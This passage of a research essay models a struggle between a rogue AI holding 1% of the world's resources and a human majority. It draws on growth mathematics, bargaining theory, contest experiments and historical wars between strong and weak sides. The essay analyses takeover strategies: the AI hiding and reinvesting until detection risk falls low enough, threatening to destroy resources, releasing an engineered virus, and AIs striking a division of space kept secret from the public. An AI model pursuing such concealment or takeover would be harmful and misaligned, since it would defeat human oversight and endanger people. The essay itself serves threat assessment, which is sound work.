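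Giving up three quarters of space is an extraordinary concession to avoid a war that people would win nine times out of ten. If people valued space in proportion to the amount they got, they should agree only if they expected a war to destroy at least 72% of it. The AI Futures Project explains the concession partly by Elara-3's horror at the deaths a war would cause. Elara-3 is also as risk-averse as the people it represents, while the rogue AIs are willing to gamble.

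Risk aversion alone could weaken the aligned side if the future were rich enough. On the curve Mohseni used for the human payoff, a guaranteed quarter of all resources is worth more than a 90% chance of everything once each unit of resources is a little over nine times as productive as before AI. People would then lose little by giving up most of space, and a rogue AI with a small chance of victory could demand a very large concession in return for not trying to win.

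Neither side trusts the other to keep the bargain, so the three AIs jointly design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce it. The public sees an arms control treaty. Only the AIs and a few top American officials know about the division of space. Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making chips that can run nothing else will take almost a year.

Until then, governments rely on cruder methods that hurt their own side. They switch off about 90% of the world's AI computing and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips so that nobody can train new models. The United States also watches its population closely for signs of biological weapons work. Only 13% of AI computing had been serving outside customers, which limits the harm, but companies still ration access and the economy falls into disarray. By the end of 2028 Consensus-1 is running on most of the chips, and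 it later divides space as agreed.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project found this course of events a little too fast and too optimistic, but took it seriously because similar things often happen in the project's crisis exercises. He thought the United States might have kept racing and won, or that a world war might have followed. The scenario's author also thought the treaty could easily have collapsed, and let it hold largely because a world war would have been harder to model.

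## Does the advantage grow if the rogue AI saves and invests everything?

A rogue AI that puts its whole unit into a struggle today has nothing left to invest, so total commitment also has an opportunity cost. If the AI lay low and reinvested its income, it might start the struggle later with much more than 1% of the world's resources. The majority's wealth would grow too, but more slowly, because people consume most of what they earn.

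Treat each side's units as capital that earns a return of g a year. The rogue AI reinvests everything, so its capital grows at the rate g. The majority consumes a fraction k of its income and reinvests the rest, so its capital grows at (1 − k)g. After t years, the ratio of the rogue AI's capital to the majority's is

e^(kgt)/99

The two sides are level when this equals 1, which happens after

t = ln(99)/(kg)

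years. Since ln(99) is about 4.6, a return of 10% and a k of 75%, close to what households and governments consume today, give 61 years. These values fit the present world fairly well. The majority's capital would grow by 2.5% a year and double about every 28 years, while Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, says that countries have recently doubled their output roughly every 30 years.

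AI could make growth much faster. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviews the researcher Damon Binder, who estimates that an economy with free labour would double about once a year, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for doubling every week. The table shows how long the rogue AI needs to catch up at these rates. Its last column uses a k of 5%, roughly the cost of everyone's basic needs.

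| Return (g) | Time for the rogue AI to double | Time to parity, k = 75% | Time to parity, k = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9 years | 61 years | 919 years |
| 69% | 1 year | 8.8 years | 133 years |
| 100% | 8.3 months | 6.1 years | 92 years |
| 3,600% | 1 week | 9 weeks | 2.5 years |

(Growth here compounds continuously, so a return of 100% multiplies capital by about 2.7 each year.)

The faster rates are speculative. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Binder had shown that such growth was possible but had said very little about how likely it was.

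### How far growth can go

The rogue AI's capital must double about 9 times to catch up if the majority consumes 75% of its income, and 133 times if the majority consumes 5%, whatever the rate of return. Nine doublings are plausible, but 133 would multiply the AI's capital by about 10^40. The Sun gives off only about 20 trillion times as much energy as people now use, so growth would run into limits on land, energy or chips long before that. The next table gives the rogue AI's share of all capital when growth stops.

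| Growth of the world economy before it stops | Rogue AI's share, k = 75% | Rogue AI's share, k = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 53% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 times | 98% | 1.4% |
| 20 trillion times | nearly 100% | 4.8% |

A frugal majority is therefore unlikely to lose its lead, even if this race continues until people and AIs have used all the Sun's energy. But a majority that keeps consuming three quarters of its income could lose its lead while the economy is still within the Earth's limits.

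The six-year figure assumes that people would keep consuming three quarters of an income that doubled every year, but they might consume a smaller share. In a standard model of saving, with logarithmic utility, people consume a fixed fraction of their wealth each year, equal to the rate at which they discount the future. If that rate is 4%, the share of income they consume, k, is 40% when the return is 10% and only 4% when the return is 100%. The product kg stays at 4%, so the rogue AI needs 115 years to catch up at any return.

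### When the rogue AI would gain by waiting

The rogue AI could attack before it reaches parity. Suppose the majority always values victory at one year's world output, even as that output grows. If the AI commits everything, its chance of winning is again the square root of its share of resources, so raising that share from 1% to 4% would double its chance from 10% to 20%. At a return of 10% and a k of 75%, reaching the 4% share would take 19 years.

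The rogue AI would have to survive those years undetected. Its chance of winning at first grows by about half of kg a year, so waiting helps only if its yearly risk of being caught and shut down is lower than that. In the 19-year example, the risk must be below 3.7% a year. At a return of 100%, the limit is 37% if the majority consumes 75% of its income, but only 2.5% if the majority consumes 5%. A rogue AI would therefore have the most reason to wait when growth is fast and the majority consumes a large share of its income.

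The rogue AI's running costs would slow it down. If they took half its income, the AI would need 184 years instead of 61 to reach parity at a 10% return. If they took more than three quarters, it would fall further behind.

A lower return would have a similar effect. To grow faster than the majority, the rogue AI must earn more than (1 − k) times the majority's return. That is only a quarter of the majority's return when k is 75%, but 95% of it when k is 5%. An AI that had to invest through front companies could easily fall short of the 95% threshold, but one that was better at investing than anyone else might exceed both.

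The race could also favour the larger side. Davidson points out that economies growing at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes, but that a leader can pull away if growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger. One country might then eventually produce more than 99% of world output. In the running example, the majority is the leader. If the two sides had separate economies, and each doubling in size raised an economy's growth rate by more than about 23%, the majority would stay ahead even while consuming three quarters of its income. But faster growth would not protect the majority from a rogue AI that invested in the majority's own companies and earned the same returns as everyone else.

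All these calculations assume that the majority lets the rogue AI keep what it earns. Halfway to parity, after 31 years at a return of 10%, the AI would hold about 9% of the world's capital. This would be about 21 units, or roughly $25 trillion in today's money, which would be hard to hide. If people noticed then and cut their consumption from 75% of income to 5%, the AI would need another 460 years to reach parity instead of 31. They could also freeze its accounts and seize its machines, since the AI would rely on courts and police to protect its property. The AI would probably fight rather than give them up, and by then its chance of winning would have risen from 10% to about 30%.

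### Why the most patient might own everything

Economists have long suspected that patient owners end up with all the capital. In 1928 Frank Ramsey conjectured that a society whose members differ in patience would eventually split into two classes, with the thrifty having all they could want and everyone else living at subsistence. Becker (1980) derived a version of this result in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*.

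In Becker's model, each household discounts the future at its own constant rate, and nobody can borrow against future wages. As capital accumulates, its return falls until it equals the discount rate of the most patient household. Everyone else would rather consume now than save at that return, so they run down their capital and then live on their wages. In a continuous-time version of the model, these less patient households run out of capital in finite time.

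If AI did all the work, people would have no wages, and returns might not fall as machines multiplied. Hayashi describes how, at a constant interest rate, households whose discount rate is above the interest rate see their wealth shrink towards nothing or subsistence, while the wealth of other households grows without limit. At returns of 69% or 100%, nearly everyone's wealth would grow. People could get much richer while their share of the world's capital shrank. The smaller share might not affect their comfort, but it would matter in a fight with the rogue AI, because the outcome would depend on relative strength.

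*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) applies similar reasoning to inequality between people. In the past, when rich people accumulated machines, workers became scarcer relative to machines. This raised wages and lowered the return on capital, because extra machines add little without workers to use them. Once AI and robots can replace workers, this check on inequality disappears. Nearly everything would then eventually belong to those among the richest people at the time of the change, or their heirs, who saved most and invested for the long run. In a note on the essay, Patel describes the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors controlling all the galaxies.

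A rogue AI looks like an extreme case of the patient investor, because it might go on reinvesting for centuries, as long as its copies kept the same aims. Wars and wasteful heirs have often broken up family fortunes, but a rogue AI would not have to leave its wealth to heirs.

This result depends on several conditions, however. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, study an economy in which new people keep arriving with no capital. They find that less patient people can then hold some of the capital permanently, and that public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy for capital can move an economy to that outcome. The tax on wages would do little if nobody earned wages. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, lists other factors that Trammell and Patel's conclusion depends on, including how easily machines replace workers,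 how quickly equipment wears out, differences in returns, and who ends up paying a tax. For a rogue AI, the most doubtful condition is that everyone else respects its property.

### A single loss or a continuing one

Christiano's view that unaligned AI gets only a one-time advantage comes from counting only the part of people's preferences that concerns the long term. If people give the long term a tenth of the weight that the AI gives it, they start the competition as if they were a tenth of their actual size, but then compete on equal terms.

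This is consistent with the growth race, where the majority loses ground every year, because the two cases differ in when people consume. If people put a tenth of their resources, 9.9 units, in a fund that reinvested everything, the fund would grow as fast as the rogue AI. The AI's share of the world's capital could then never rise above 9.2%, whatever people did with the other 89.1 units. If people instead consumed three quarters of all their income every year, the AI's share would have no such limit.

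The majority may partly have such a fund already. If members as patient as the rogue AI own a tenth of the majority's capital, their reinvestment would have the same effect without any public plan. The inequality that worries Trammell and Patel could therefore help contain a rogue AI, although the people it protects might own very little. This would work only if the patient investors used their wealth against the AI when needed.

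Christiano adds that a majority might take back even a one-time advantage by taxing savers. In the growth race, taxing the rogue AI's investment income at the rate k would cancel its advantage, since it would then reinvest the same fraction as everyone else. With a 10% return and a k of 75%, this is the same as taxing its capital at 7.5% a year.

Korinek and Lockwood recommend a lower rate in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. They consider an economy in which autonomous AI systems produce most of the value and use a growing share of it for purposes that never benefit human consumers. The government must decide how much of the AI's capital to "harvest" for people now and how much to leave to grow. In their simple model, the best annual tax on that capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%.

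That rate is meant to give people the most benefit from the AI's capital, not to stop the AI from overtaking them. At a return of 10% and a k of 75%, it would delay parity from 61 years to 131, but at a return of 100%, only from 6.1 years to 6.5.

A tax on all capital could reach even a rogue AI that hid and filed no tax return, because governments could tax a shell company's assets without knowing who was behind it. But most of the revenue would come from people's own capital. If they then consumed the revenue, both sides would grow more slowly and the gap between their growth rates would stay the same. The tax would narrow that gap only if people reinvested some of the revenue. It would also have to apply everywhere, or the AI could move its capital to the country with the lowest rate. Trammell and Patel call for a highly progressive global tax on capital.

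### Rivals that want only to grow

A fund that reinvested everything would match a rogue AI that was saving for some later purpose, but might not match one that valued growth for its own sake. In a July 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith argues that good values might have a lasting disadvantage against such a rival, even if people solved the technical problem of aligning AI.

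Strategy-stealing works between someone who wants to fill the universe with happy beings and an AI that wants to fill it with paperclips, because they differ only in what they finally do with their resources. Carlsmith contrasts them with "locusts", whose only aim is to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Locusts might burn a whole galaxy to travel 1% faster to the next one. The paperclip maximiser would not do that, because it would have nothing left to make into paperclips.

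On Earth, an edge of 1% would hardly matter. If the majority earned 100% a year and reinvested everything, a rogue AI earning 101% would take 460 years to catch up, and growth would have stopped by then. In space, a 1% edge in speed could decide who reaches a galaxy first. Andromeda is about 2.5 million light years away, so at close to the speed of light, a fleet that was 1% slower would need a head start of about 25,000 years to arrive at the same time. But if both sides could travel at almost exactly the speed of light, burning more galaxies to go faster would bring no advantage.

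Two paperclip maximisers racing to colonise space would both prefer to waste less, so they might agree to slow down. Carlsmith argues that locusts would refuse because they want to burn resources for its own sake. They would also enjoy an arms race that everyone else would make sacrifices to avoid.

The bargaining model from the previous section gives the same result. In that model, war would destroy 10 units, so both sides preferred any deal that gave the rogue AI between 9 and 19 units. A locust that values burnt resources as highly as captured ones would count the 10 destroyed units as a gain. It would therefore demand at least 19, and the range of acceptable deals would disappear.

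If people can't bargain with locusts, they have to stop anyone from creating them or keep them from growing powerful. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a lot of this control, but is also frightened by it. A government strong enough to prevent dangerous competitors everywhere could become a tyranny, or end growth and discovery.

Carlsmith concedes that the example is "a little cheat-sy", because it gives the opponent the most awkward values possible. Most rogue AIs would presumably want something besides growth. Still, an AI that came to value growth for its own sake might gain an advantage over its rivals, so prolonged competition could push AIs toward valuing growth this way, even if none did at first.

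In the comments on the talk, one reader doubted that locusts would do as much damage as Carlsmith feared. The reader put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80%, so leaving locusts completely unchecked might lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. The reader argued that distances in space are huge and attacks take a lot of resources, so whoever reached a galaxy first could hold it with a small fraction of the galaxy's resources, unless an attacker used far more. The reader agreed that people would need serious precautions if defence turned out to be weak, or while they were still unsure.

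The 80% is a personal estimate, and the commenter raised a counterargument. The most efficient structures in space may be too large to dodge an attack, in which case defending a galaxy would mean giving up the best ways of using it. The 20% also leaves out vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which a region of space collapses into a lower-energy state and the collapse spreads, destroying everything it reaches. The commenter thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that some civilisation could trigger it. A rogue AI that could do so would be dangerous even with less than 1% of the world's resources.

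A strong defence also protects whoever arrives first, whatever their values. According to another comment, a race to launch space probes could disadvantage people who want to stop and reflect. The majority has 99 times the rogue AI's resources for such a race, but it can use them only if it notices that the race has started. Davidson considers whether a country with 60% of world output could seize more than 90% of the solar system's resources, but generally expects such a grab to secure a lead that a country already has. A rogue AI with 1% of resources would have to either become dominant on Earth first or launch its probes before anyone could stop them.

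## What do experiments and past wars show?

The contest models assume that each side works out how much effort serves it best and then makes that effort. Economists have tested this by paying volunteers, mostly students, to compete for small sums. In a typical experiment, each player receives some tokens, spends some on, in effect, lottery tickets, and keeps the rest. Each player's chance of winning equals their share of the tickets, which is the contest success function at m = 1.

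### Rich and poor players

In *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (1998), Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith tested the paradox of power with 279 people in 24 experiments. Players divided their resources between producing and fighting over what they had produced. Their choices came much closer to the equilibrium, in which each side looks after itself, than to the cooperative outcome that would have earned the group most. They moved somewhat towards cooperation, especially when the same two people played each other repeatedly, so they fought a little less than the theory predicts.

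*On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict* (Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues, 2013) describes the results on the paradox as broad support for the model's qualitative predictions. Such support doesn't establish how large the effect is.

Decisiveness seems to matter roughly as the theory predicts. *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus* (Clarke and Sopher, 2017) notes that Durham and colleagues tested two levels of decisiveness and saw more fighting at the higher one. It also summarises a later experiment led by Lacomba, in which inequality between the players grew when the larger effort always won and shrank when the contest left more to chance.

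A team experiment better shows the size of the effect. Hargreaves Heap, Ramalingam and colleagues (2015), in *‘Doggedness’ or ‘disengagement’?*, set pairs of three-person teams against each other for a prize of 120 tokens, over 20 rounds. The two teams had 300 tokens between them in each round, but in some pairs the members of one team were richer. In equilibrium each team would spend 20 tokens however rich it was, so the poorer team would have an even chance of winning. The table shows what the teams actually spent. The last column gives the poorer team's chance of winning, calculated from average spending.

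| Tokens per member (poorer, richer) | Spent by poorer team | Spent by richer team | Poorer team's share of resources | Poorer team's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 58% | 58% | 50% | 50% |
| 45, 55 | 60% | 57% | 45% | 46% |
| 40, 60 | 73% | 60% | 40% | 45% |
| 20, 80 | 53% | 52% | 20% | 20% |

Moderately poorer teams fought harder, which narrowed the gap a little. When a team had only a quarter of its rival's resources, the extra effort disappeared and its chance of winning matched its share of resources almost exactly. In the first five rounds, 24% of the members of these very poor teams gave nothing, compared with 6% in the moderately poor ones.

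These figures overstate how much people were willing to fight. Each token a member gave also paid half a token to everyone on the team, so people had a reason to give even without a rival. Members of the richest teams gave no more than people with the same endowment who had no rival. The extra effort of the moderately poor teams is also statistically fragile, because it appears clearly in a regression but only weakly in simple averages.

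Still, the teams behaved as if they were choosing what fraction of their resources to spend, whereas in theory they should have chosen an absolute amount. Doing the same would help the majority. If it spent 52% of its resources, as the richest teams did, it would put in 51.5 units and leave a fully committed rogue AI with a 1.9% chance of winning. But the largest resource ratio in the experiment was four to one, and nobody has shown that teams would behave this way at 99 to one.

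### When more money means less fighting

Wealth can also weaken the desire to win. In Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2019), *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict*, three players competed for a prize of 180 tokens in each of 25 rounds. The predicted bid was 40 tokens at every budget. With a budget of 90 tokens, players bid an average of 46. With 180 tokens the average rose to 70, but with 540 it fell back to 46.

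The first increase could come from mistakes, because a larger budget leaves room for larger ones, but mistakes would not explain the fall. Baik and colleagues suggest that players with plenty of money care less about winning more money. To test this, they again gave players 180 tokens to bid with in each round, plus a single payment of 360 tokens that could not be used for bidding. The average bid was 47, so simply being richer seems to have removed the extra spending.

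This explanation depends on players being risk-averse, but their caution in a separate gambling task did not predict their bids. Still, Chowdhury and Moffatt found the same rise and fall in pooled data from earlier contest experiments. Baik and colleagues also cite Miguel and co-authors (2004), who found that poor rainfall, which cuts incomes, led to more conflict in sub-Saharan Africa. But a failed harvest also reduces the productive work people would give up to fight, so opportunity cost would explain that pattern too.

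All the players in a session had the same budget, so the experiment did not directly test a rich side against a poor one. A majority that has 99 units and values victory at 100 is closest to the middle case, in which players bid 74% more than predicted. If the majority overspent by the same proportion, its effort would rise from 9 units to 15.7 and the rogue AI's chance would fall from 10% to 6%. The AI could not overspend in response, because it would already be spending everything it had.

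Overspending is common in these experiments. It was the usual result in the 30 that *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2023) re-examines. But it would be rash to expect the same in a struggle with an AI, because a player who overbids loses a few pence, whereas a government would have to take the money from voters.

The wealth effect would matter most if AI made people several times richer while the prize stayed the same. It should matter much less if they feared extinction, since even a very rich majority would then stand to lose far more than it could spend.

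### Underdogs and favourites

The theory also predicts that both players will spend less when one has an advantage. March and Sahm (2016), in *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, tested this with 192 students. Each had 600 points to spend in every round, and they competed in pairs for a prize of 200 points and later for one of 1,000. In half the sessions, one player in each pair got two lottery tickets for every point and the other got one. In theory, both should then have spent a ninth less than in an even contest.

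In the later rounds with the larger prize, weaker players spent 26.5% less than players in even contests, while stronger players spent only 0.5% less. The weaker player's chance of winning was therefore about 27% instead of the predicted 33%. March and Sahm suggest that stronger players come to feel they deserve to win and keep spending to avoid disappointment.

With the larger prize, the weaker players' average effort rose from 155 points in the first three rounds to 230 in the last three, so they seemed to get over their discouragement. But the more cautious half of the participants in each session played the weaker role first, and the bolder half played it later. Cautious people put in less effort for the larger prize, so some of the rise may have come from the change of players rather than from learning.

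Results for underdogs vary across other experiments. Fonseca found that both sides held back, though the prize was only 20 pence. Fallucchi, Ramalingam and colleagues (2021) compared unequal resources, abilities and outcomes, and found that players with less ability reacted very aggressively, while players with other disadvantages did not. In *All-pay contests with unordered cost asymmetry* (2025), where contestants faced different costs, the weakest tended to take part more often than the theory predicts, which is that they should stay out much of the time. A majority should therefore not assume that a hopeless position would keep a rogue AI from fighting.

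Results about favourites are easier to apply here, because the favourite in the running example consists mostly of people. If being ahead doesn't make people relax, the majority might keep up its effort after taking the lead.

Players who differ in how much they value the prize often use rules of thumb. In *Sequential Contests with Incomplete Information*, Brookins, Matros and Tzachrista had one player bid first and let the other see that bid before bidding. First movers bid about half of what the prize was worth to them, although the equilibrium bid for two players with equal valuations is a quarter of the prize's value. Second movers mostly gave up, matched the first bid or bid slightly more, regardless of how much they valued the prize.

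The second habit would be dangerous in a majority reacting to an attack. If the majority valued victory at 100 units and only matched the rogue AI's single unit, the AI would have an even chance of winning. If the majority instead moved first and bid half its valuation, or 50 units, the AI's chance would be 2%.

### Making peace in the laboratory

Some experiments let players avoid fighting. Lacomba and colleagues gave two players equal endowments to divide between earning income and fighting. If neither spent anything on fighting, both kept all their income. Otherwise a lottery picked a winner, who decided how much of the loser's income to take. In equilibrium, each player would spend half their endowment on fighting and the winner would take all of the loser's income.

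In some versions, the loser could destroy their own income to keep it from the winner. When players met a new opponent each time, this option could reduce spending on the fight, because winning was worth less. That supports the earlier argument that a rogue AI could weaken the majority's resistance by threatening to destroy part of the prize if it lost.

When the same two players met repeatedly, some pairs stopped fighting altogether, often after fighting a lot at first. To stop the fighting, one player first had to disarm while the other might still attack, or win a fight and then take nothing. A majority could hardly send either signal to a rogue AI that was trying to take permanent control, because one unanswered attack might end the contest.

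In Clarke and Sopher's experiment, two players each set aside some units for defence, then bargained over how to divide the rest. If they could not agree, a lottery weighted by their defences gave everything left to one of them. In some sessions both players started with 5 units, and in others one had 7 and the other 3. Most people put more into defence than a risk-neutral player should, but they also compromised more often than predicted, even when they could expect to gain more by fighting. Clarke and Sopher found signs of both risk aversion and generosity. A rogue AI might have neither, in which case only the majority would be inclined to settle for less than it could expect to gain by fighting.

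### Strength and the willingness to suffer

The British students in Baik's experiment earned about £13 each. Wars have more realistic stakes but far messier data. Political scientists have long asked why the weaker side sometimes wins.

In *War Power and the Willingness to Suffer* (1972), Steven Rosen distinguished a side's strength, or ability to harm its enemy, from its willingness to suffer harm. A weaker side can compensate by being willing to suffer more. But the side with more revenue usually won the wars Rosen compared, so willingness to suffer cannot have made up for lower revenue very often.

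Vietnam is the standard example of a war in which unequal stakes affected the outcome. The Vietnamese government announced in 1995 that 1.1 million communist fighters had died, compared with about 58,000 Americans. As a share of population, the communist death toll was about a hundred times the American one, even if we count the people of both North and South Vietnam.

A rogue AI with 1 unit of resources against a majority with 99 cannot lose more than its 1 unit, which limits how much a hundredfold advantage in endurance can help it. If each side destroys the other's resources at a rate proportional to its own size, the AI would destroy about 0.005 units, worth roughly $6 billion, before losing its whole unit. It could win by endurance only if the majority gave up before losing that much.

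A rogue AI could improve on this by hiding, or by choosing attacks that need very few resources for the damage they do, such as releasing an engineered virus. North Vietnam also avoided many battles it would have lost, and each year it had new recruits to replace the dead. Copies of an AI are even easier to replace than soldiers, but the machines they run on are not.

### Why big nations lose small wars

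In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, Andrew Mack (1975) traced the difference in endurance to what each side stood to lose. Insurgents in Algeria or Vietnam could not invade the country they were fighting, so its survival was never in doubt, while their own often was. The war was total for the insurgents but limited for their opponent, whose government had to weigh it against other goals. As casualties and spending rose, opposition grew at home until the stronger country withdrew, often without having been defeated militarily.

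In the running example's terms, V_M was small. The Congressional Research Service estimated in 2010 that the Vietnam War took about 2.3% of American output in 1968, its most expensive year. A majority that spent the same share of its output would leave a rogue AI with about a 30% chance of winning. Mack argued from a handful of cases, which illustrate how a strong country can lose but not how often it does.

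Ivan Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001) covers about 200 wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side had at least ten times the other's material power, measured by population and armed forces. The stronger side won 71% of them, but its win rate fell steadily over the period.

If ten times the power meant ten times the resources, and both sides committed the same fraction of them, the weaker side would have won 9% of the time at m = 1. The third column of the table shows how many times larger the weaker side's fraction would have to be to explain how often it won. The last column applies that ratio to the running example.

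| Period | Wars won by the weaker side | Weaker side's commitment relative to the stronger side's | Rogue AI's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 12% | 1.4 times | 1.4% |
| 1850–1899 | 21% | 2.7 times | 2.6% |
| 1900–1949 | 35% | 5.4 times | 5.2% |
| 1950–1998 | 55% | 12.2 times | 11% |

Even in the last row, the worst for strong countries, the rogue AI has little more than the 10% it has when the majority values victory at one year's output. The comparison is rough. Ten to one was the minimum for inclusion, so many of the actual gaps were wider. In those cases, the weaker side's commitment would have to be even greater.

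The weaker sides may not have been more committed, because luck would explain the overall record equally well. If both sides committed everything and m were about 0.39, the weaker side would win 29% of wars at ten to one, and a rogue AI with 1 unit would have a 14% chance of winning. With equal luck and unequal commitment, the same record implies that the AI's chance is about 4%. Many weaker sides also had help from abroad, especially during the Cold War, when one superpower often armed the other's enemies.

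### A rival explanation from strategy

Arreguín-Toft doubted that unequal stakes could explain the pattern. Strong countries often fight small wars as if their survival depended on them, for instance because they fear that one defeat will lead to others. In the nineteenth century, strong countries also had less at stake than their opponents, yet they nearly always won.

His own explanation was that the outcome depended on each side's strategy. A direct strategy targets the enemy's armed forces, as in conventional attack and defence. An indirect strategy targets the enemy's will to fight, as guerrillas do, or as armies do when they attack civilians to break resistance. The stronger side won 76% of the time when both sides used the same kind of strategy, but the weaker side won 63% of the time when they used different kinds. Guerrilla methods spread during the twentieth century, which would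 account for the trend.

The two explanations overlap more than this suggests. A guerrilla army that avoids battle wins by making the war last longer than its opponent will tolerate, which works best if the opponent has little at stake. The 63% also doesn't measure what a change of strategy would achieve, because weaker sides probably chose guerrilla warfare more often where they had mountains to hide in and villagers to feed them.

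The finding about matching strategies is the more useful part for a struggle with a rogue AI, and it resembles Christiano's idea of strategy-stealing. If the AI fought through sabotage and hidden copies, the majority would do better to hunt for it with AI systems on its own networks than to bomb data centres. But one way armies have matched guerrillas is by terrorising the population that supports them. An aligned majority would refuse to do that to its own people, and the AI has no population of its own.

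### What the stronger side wants

Patricia Sullivan argued that the result depends on what the stronger side wants to achieve. *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007) examined 122 wars and military interventions by major powers after the Second World War. Some aims, such as seizing territory or removing a government, can be achieved with enough force alone. Others require the enemy to change its behaviour, so its tolerance for suffering matters more. Strong countries are likely to misjudge the second kind of war, because an opponent's resolve is harder to measure than its military strength. In *Who Wins?* (2012), Sullivan reports that the five major powers had failed to achieve their main political aim in almost 40% of their operations against weaker opponents since 1945.

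A majority that wanted to delete a rogue AI and seize its machines would have an aim that force can achieve without the AI's cooperation, so the majority's resources should count heavily. If it could not find all the copies and had to persuade the AI to stop, its success would depend on how much the AI was willing to lose. It might also have to persuade foreign governments or companies to switch off machines the AI was using, and their willingness to suffer would then matter too.

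The same distinction applies to the rogue AI. If it could run power stations and factories with its own robots, it would need only force. If it still needed people to work for it after a victory, it would have to make billions of them obey, and 1% of the world's resources would do little to achieve that.

### A war that nobody can leave

In most of these wars the stronger side could go home. France left Algeria and the United States left Vietnam, and both remained rich and powerful. A majority that gave up against a rogue AI seeking permanent control would have nowhere to withdraw to. Mack's argument is therefore a reason to expect the majority to keep fighting once people understand the threat, because their own survival would also be at stake.

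Governments fighting rebels on their own territory are a closer comparison, since they can't leave either. Sri Lanka's government fought the Tamil Tigers for 26 years and destroyed them in 2009. South Vietnam's government was also fighting on its own territory, but it collapsed two years after the last American combat troops left, despite having lost more than 200,000 soldiers in the war. High stakes make a side willing to fight, but it also needs money and competent leaders to win.

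A richer country may also keep fighting a war it could abandon. In 1941, Japan's leaders hoped the United States would tire of a distant war and negotiate. Japan eventually committed a much larger share of its income than America did, but not nearly enough to offset America's much larger economy. A rogue AI that counted on human indifference could make the same mistake.

While the danger seemed far away, the majority might still behave like a country that can leave a war and go home. People who saw a rogue AI as another company's or country's problem would treat the early fighting as a small war they could sit out.

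The historical win rates also cover only the disputes that led to war. Most weak countries that expect to lose give in without fighting, so those that fought probably had better prospects than their size suggested. Strong countries also avoid some wars that look too damaging. For both reasons, the 29% win rate for weaker sides doesn't measure the chance that a randomly chosen weak country would have won.

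A rogue AI could be even more selective, because it could hide until conditions suited it and would not have to answer an insult or defend a border. If it attacked by choice, the majority should assume that it had found some advantage that doesn't show up in a count of resources. If it attacked because people had discovered and cornered it, the attack would reveal much less about its chances.
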